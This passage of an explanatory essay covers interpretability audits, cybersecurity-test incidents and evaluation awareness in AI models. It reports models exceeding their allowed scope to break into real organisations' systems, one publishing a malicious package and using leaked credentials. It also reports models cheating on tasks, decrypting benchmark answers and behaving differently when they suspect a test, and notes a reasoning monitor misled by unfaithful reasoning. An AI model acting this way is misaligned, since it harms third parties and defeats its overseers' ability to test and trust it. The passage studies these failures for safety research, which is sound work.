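$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

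It is an attempt to undo superposition, and ideally each direction $d_i$ stands for one feature that a person can name. Some of the features active in this model related to reward models and their preferences, and from these the auditors learned what to search for in the data.

The result is the clearest case in which evidence about a model's internals and training revealed something that conversation with it did not. It doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretability, because the winning teams also had the training data, which included documents that spelled out the odd preferences. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents. In a follow-up, the researchers showed that SAEs could provide clues without the data, but by then they knew what they were looking for.

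### The 2026 incidents

Real accidents provided the opposite case, in which a change of setting exposed what explanations had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models, during tests of their hacking ability, broke into outside organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a machine in a fictional scenario. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

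The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the company thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. An unreleased research model broke into systems near its assigned target but stopped when it came across a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one.

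Earlier tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had shown that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user's sake, but Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8's and better than almost all earlier Claude models'. No earlier cybersecurity exercise had combined the conditions present in the accident, which mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and offered no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

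#### The first explanation and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the first public account of the incidents, which it treated as closer to operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models kept calling the internet a simulation, so it seemed that they had attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading and conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

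One experiment explains the change of mind. The researchers showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the written reasoning in the original run clearly treated only about 1% as real. Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original reasoning did not address the question for 27% of the results. But it described 72% of them as part of the simulation. The research model had a smaller gap of the same kind, 66% against 31%, during the part of its run in which it was trying to work out where it was.

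A biased reading of the evidence is still compatible with a sincere mistake. So the researchers also edited the transcripts, ran the models again from the edited point, and recorded what they did:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the systems were real | Reasoning that allows for a real target rises from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the exercise stay at about 45% |
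| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fall to 0%; in 22% of runs the model looks for a simulated alternative |
| Research model | "This is real" written into its reasoning | Stops within ten actions in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
| Research model | "This is simulated" written into its reasoning | Never stops |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacks much less often |

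The first row is the strongest evidence against the July account. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the systems were simulated, evidence that made its reasoning lean toward thinking they were real should have reduced the attacks. It didn't, so the stated reason failed the test for a counterfactual explanation. The second row limits this conclusion, because the model did respond when the evidence left no room for doubt. The text of the reasoning mattered much more for the research model, but the two cases are not fully comparable, because the researchers edited the evidence for Mythos 5 and the reasoning itself for the research model.

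The 5.5% figure also changes the assessment of the research model. The model stopped by itself in the real incident, which looked reassuring, but in replays from the same point it carried on almost every time. A single good outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome was, so judging the model requires repeated runs.

#### Looking inside

The researchers also applied two interpretability tools. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 took 234 actions in which its reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's paragraph indicated that the environment was real. The other tool compares activations with those that typically come before a given word. Words such as "probably" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

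These differences are small, and the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details. It described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but it may only have been summarising the text, which did argue for continuing. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. This is odd, given that the chain of thought had led to a wrong conclusion in the July report, and it shows that the internal tools are still far from being able to settle a dispute about a model's reasons.

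Still, the inquiry into reasons helped show what needed fixing, which the break-ins alone could not. Better isolation of the test environment would address an innocent mistake, but a habit of reading evidence in favour of finishing the task could appear in any setting and calls for different training. The inquiry also revealed a problem with relying on stated reasoning as a safety check. One of the company's newer monitoring programs, which reads that reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the text led it to treat the incident as having no real consequences. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was plausible but not faithful.

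#### A second incident

A model can exceed a test's intended scope even without a misconfiguration. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was their practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

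The institute's researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid grounds for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes everything as a simulation in its reasoning.

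Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had earlier rated it "very low" and attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet.

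Any behavioural test has this weakness if the model can recognise it. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $a$ when it suspects a test and at a rate $b$ when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a share $s$ of test runs and a share $d$ of real uses. The test measures $sa + (1-s)b$, real use produces $da + (1-d)b$, and the difference between them is

$$(s - d)(a - b).$$

The test is accurate if the model is equally suspicious everywhere ($s = d$) or if suspicion has no effect on it ($a = b$). Otherwise, running the same test more times won't correct the error. The scanner border in the X-ray example poses a similar problem, but here the feature that varies too little is the model's assessment of its surroundings.

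Anthropic's November 2026 documents on Mythos 5.2 supply part of this formula. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. The system card reports such scores for 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

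*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes the system card for giving almost no information about which way the suspicion changed the model's choices, or by how much. This missing quantity is $a - b$ in the formula. The 43% is not $s$ either, because it leaves out transcripts in which the model suspected a test but the suspicion had no effect.

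$a - b$ could be positive or negative. A model that expects to be graded on honesty may behave better when it suspects a test, but it may behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real, as first appeared to happen in the hacking incidents. A test could therefore make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

One outside measurement exists, for a single environment. The cheating study by peralice used a programming task with a tempting shortcut, and added one line at the start of the prompt to the effect that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. These are the shares of runs in which the model took the shortcut:

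| Model | Without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Anthropic's announcement explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to both. The newer model cheated less either way but was far more sensitive to the line. If it suspected a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real uses, and the two cheating rates held everywhere, it would cheat in about 10% of test runs and about 31% of real uses.

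Those shares are invented, and the measured rates also need careful interpretation. The line reveals the test and mentions that behaviour is being measured, which the model may have taken as a hint about what the user wanted. The task was already an obvious trap without the line, so the 34% rate may partly reflect the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The model also cheated on another flawed task that was not built as a trap, and overall it seemed to make false claims and exploit graders at a rate similar to that of Opus 5.5.

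A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort measurements of its ability as well as its conduct. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs on a benchmark of hard-to-find facts in which the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could search the web.

Anthropic trains its models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. This property, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, is robustness to one particular change of input. Anthropic can't yet say how close it has come to achieving this, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company thinks. Interpretability can partly address this problem, because a tool that reads activations can detect suspicion even when the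 model doesn't mention it, provided the tool is reliable on the transcripts in question.

### Tools that read activations face new data too

The simplest such tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations $h$ as input. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies a concept, such as harmful intent, as present if the result is above zero. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, so a probe, like any other classifier, can learn a shortcut.

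Suppose someone trains a probe for test awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary conversations. Let $h_1$ be $+1$ if the model treats the prompt as a test and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $h_2$ be $+1$ for multiple-choice questions and $-1$ for anything else. If all the benchmark questions in the training data are multiple choice and none of the conversations are, the probe $h_1 + 2h_2$ makes no errors on that data. But if a student later pastes in multiple-choice homework and the model doesn't treat it as a test, the probe outputs $-1 + 2 = 1$, a false positive for test awareness.

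In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model. Some probes used the activations directly, and others used only a few features from an SAE. The team compared them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from sources not used in the probes' training.

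The direct probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe with around 20 features did well on new prompts from familiar sources but clearly worse on those from unfamiliar sources. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on SAEs.

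This result was disappointing because a probe built on named features might be expected to survive a change of data better. A person can check that it relies on a feature for "requests for dangerous information" and not on one for punctuation. One likely reason for the failure is that the dictionary is itself fitted to data and leaves out part of the activations. If the missing part matters for the new prompts, no selection of features will recover it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a much larger collection of datasets. SAE probes had no consistent advantage over simpler methods under several difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data.

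Neither study contradicts the audit by Marks and colleagues. Training a probe requires examples of the concept, and the audit teams had none because they didn't know what the objective was. Developers who know what they want to detect can train a direct probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

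Direct probes can also fail when the kind of prompt changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when prompts went from short to long. A new way of combining the scores of individual tokens handled the longer prompts, but handling the full range of shifts they tested, including conversations with many turns, also required more varied training data. The researchers could count the probes' errors because they had labels for the new prompts.

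Nobody has such labels for the 2026 incidents. When the autoencoder's text indicated that the internet was real and Mythos 5's reasoning described it as simulated, there was no independent record of the model's internal state to check either against. Anthropic could only check whether different tools agreed, which is weaker evidence than a test against known answers. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 also depends on readings of activations, so part of the rise from 32% could come from the tools responding differently to a new model.
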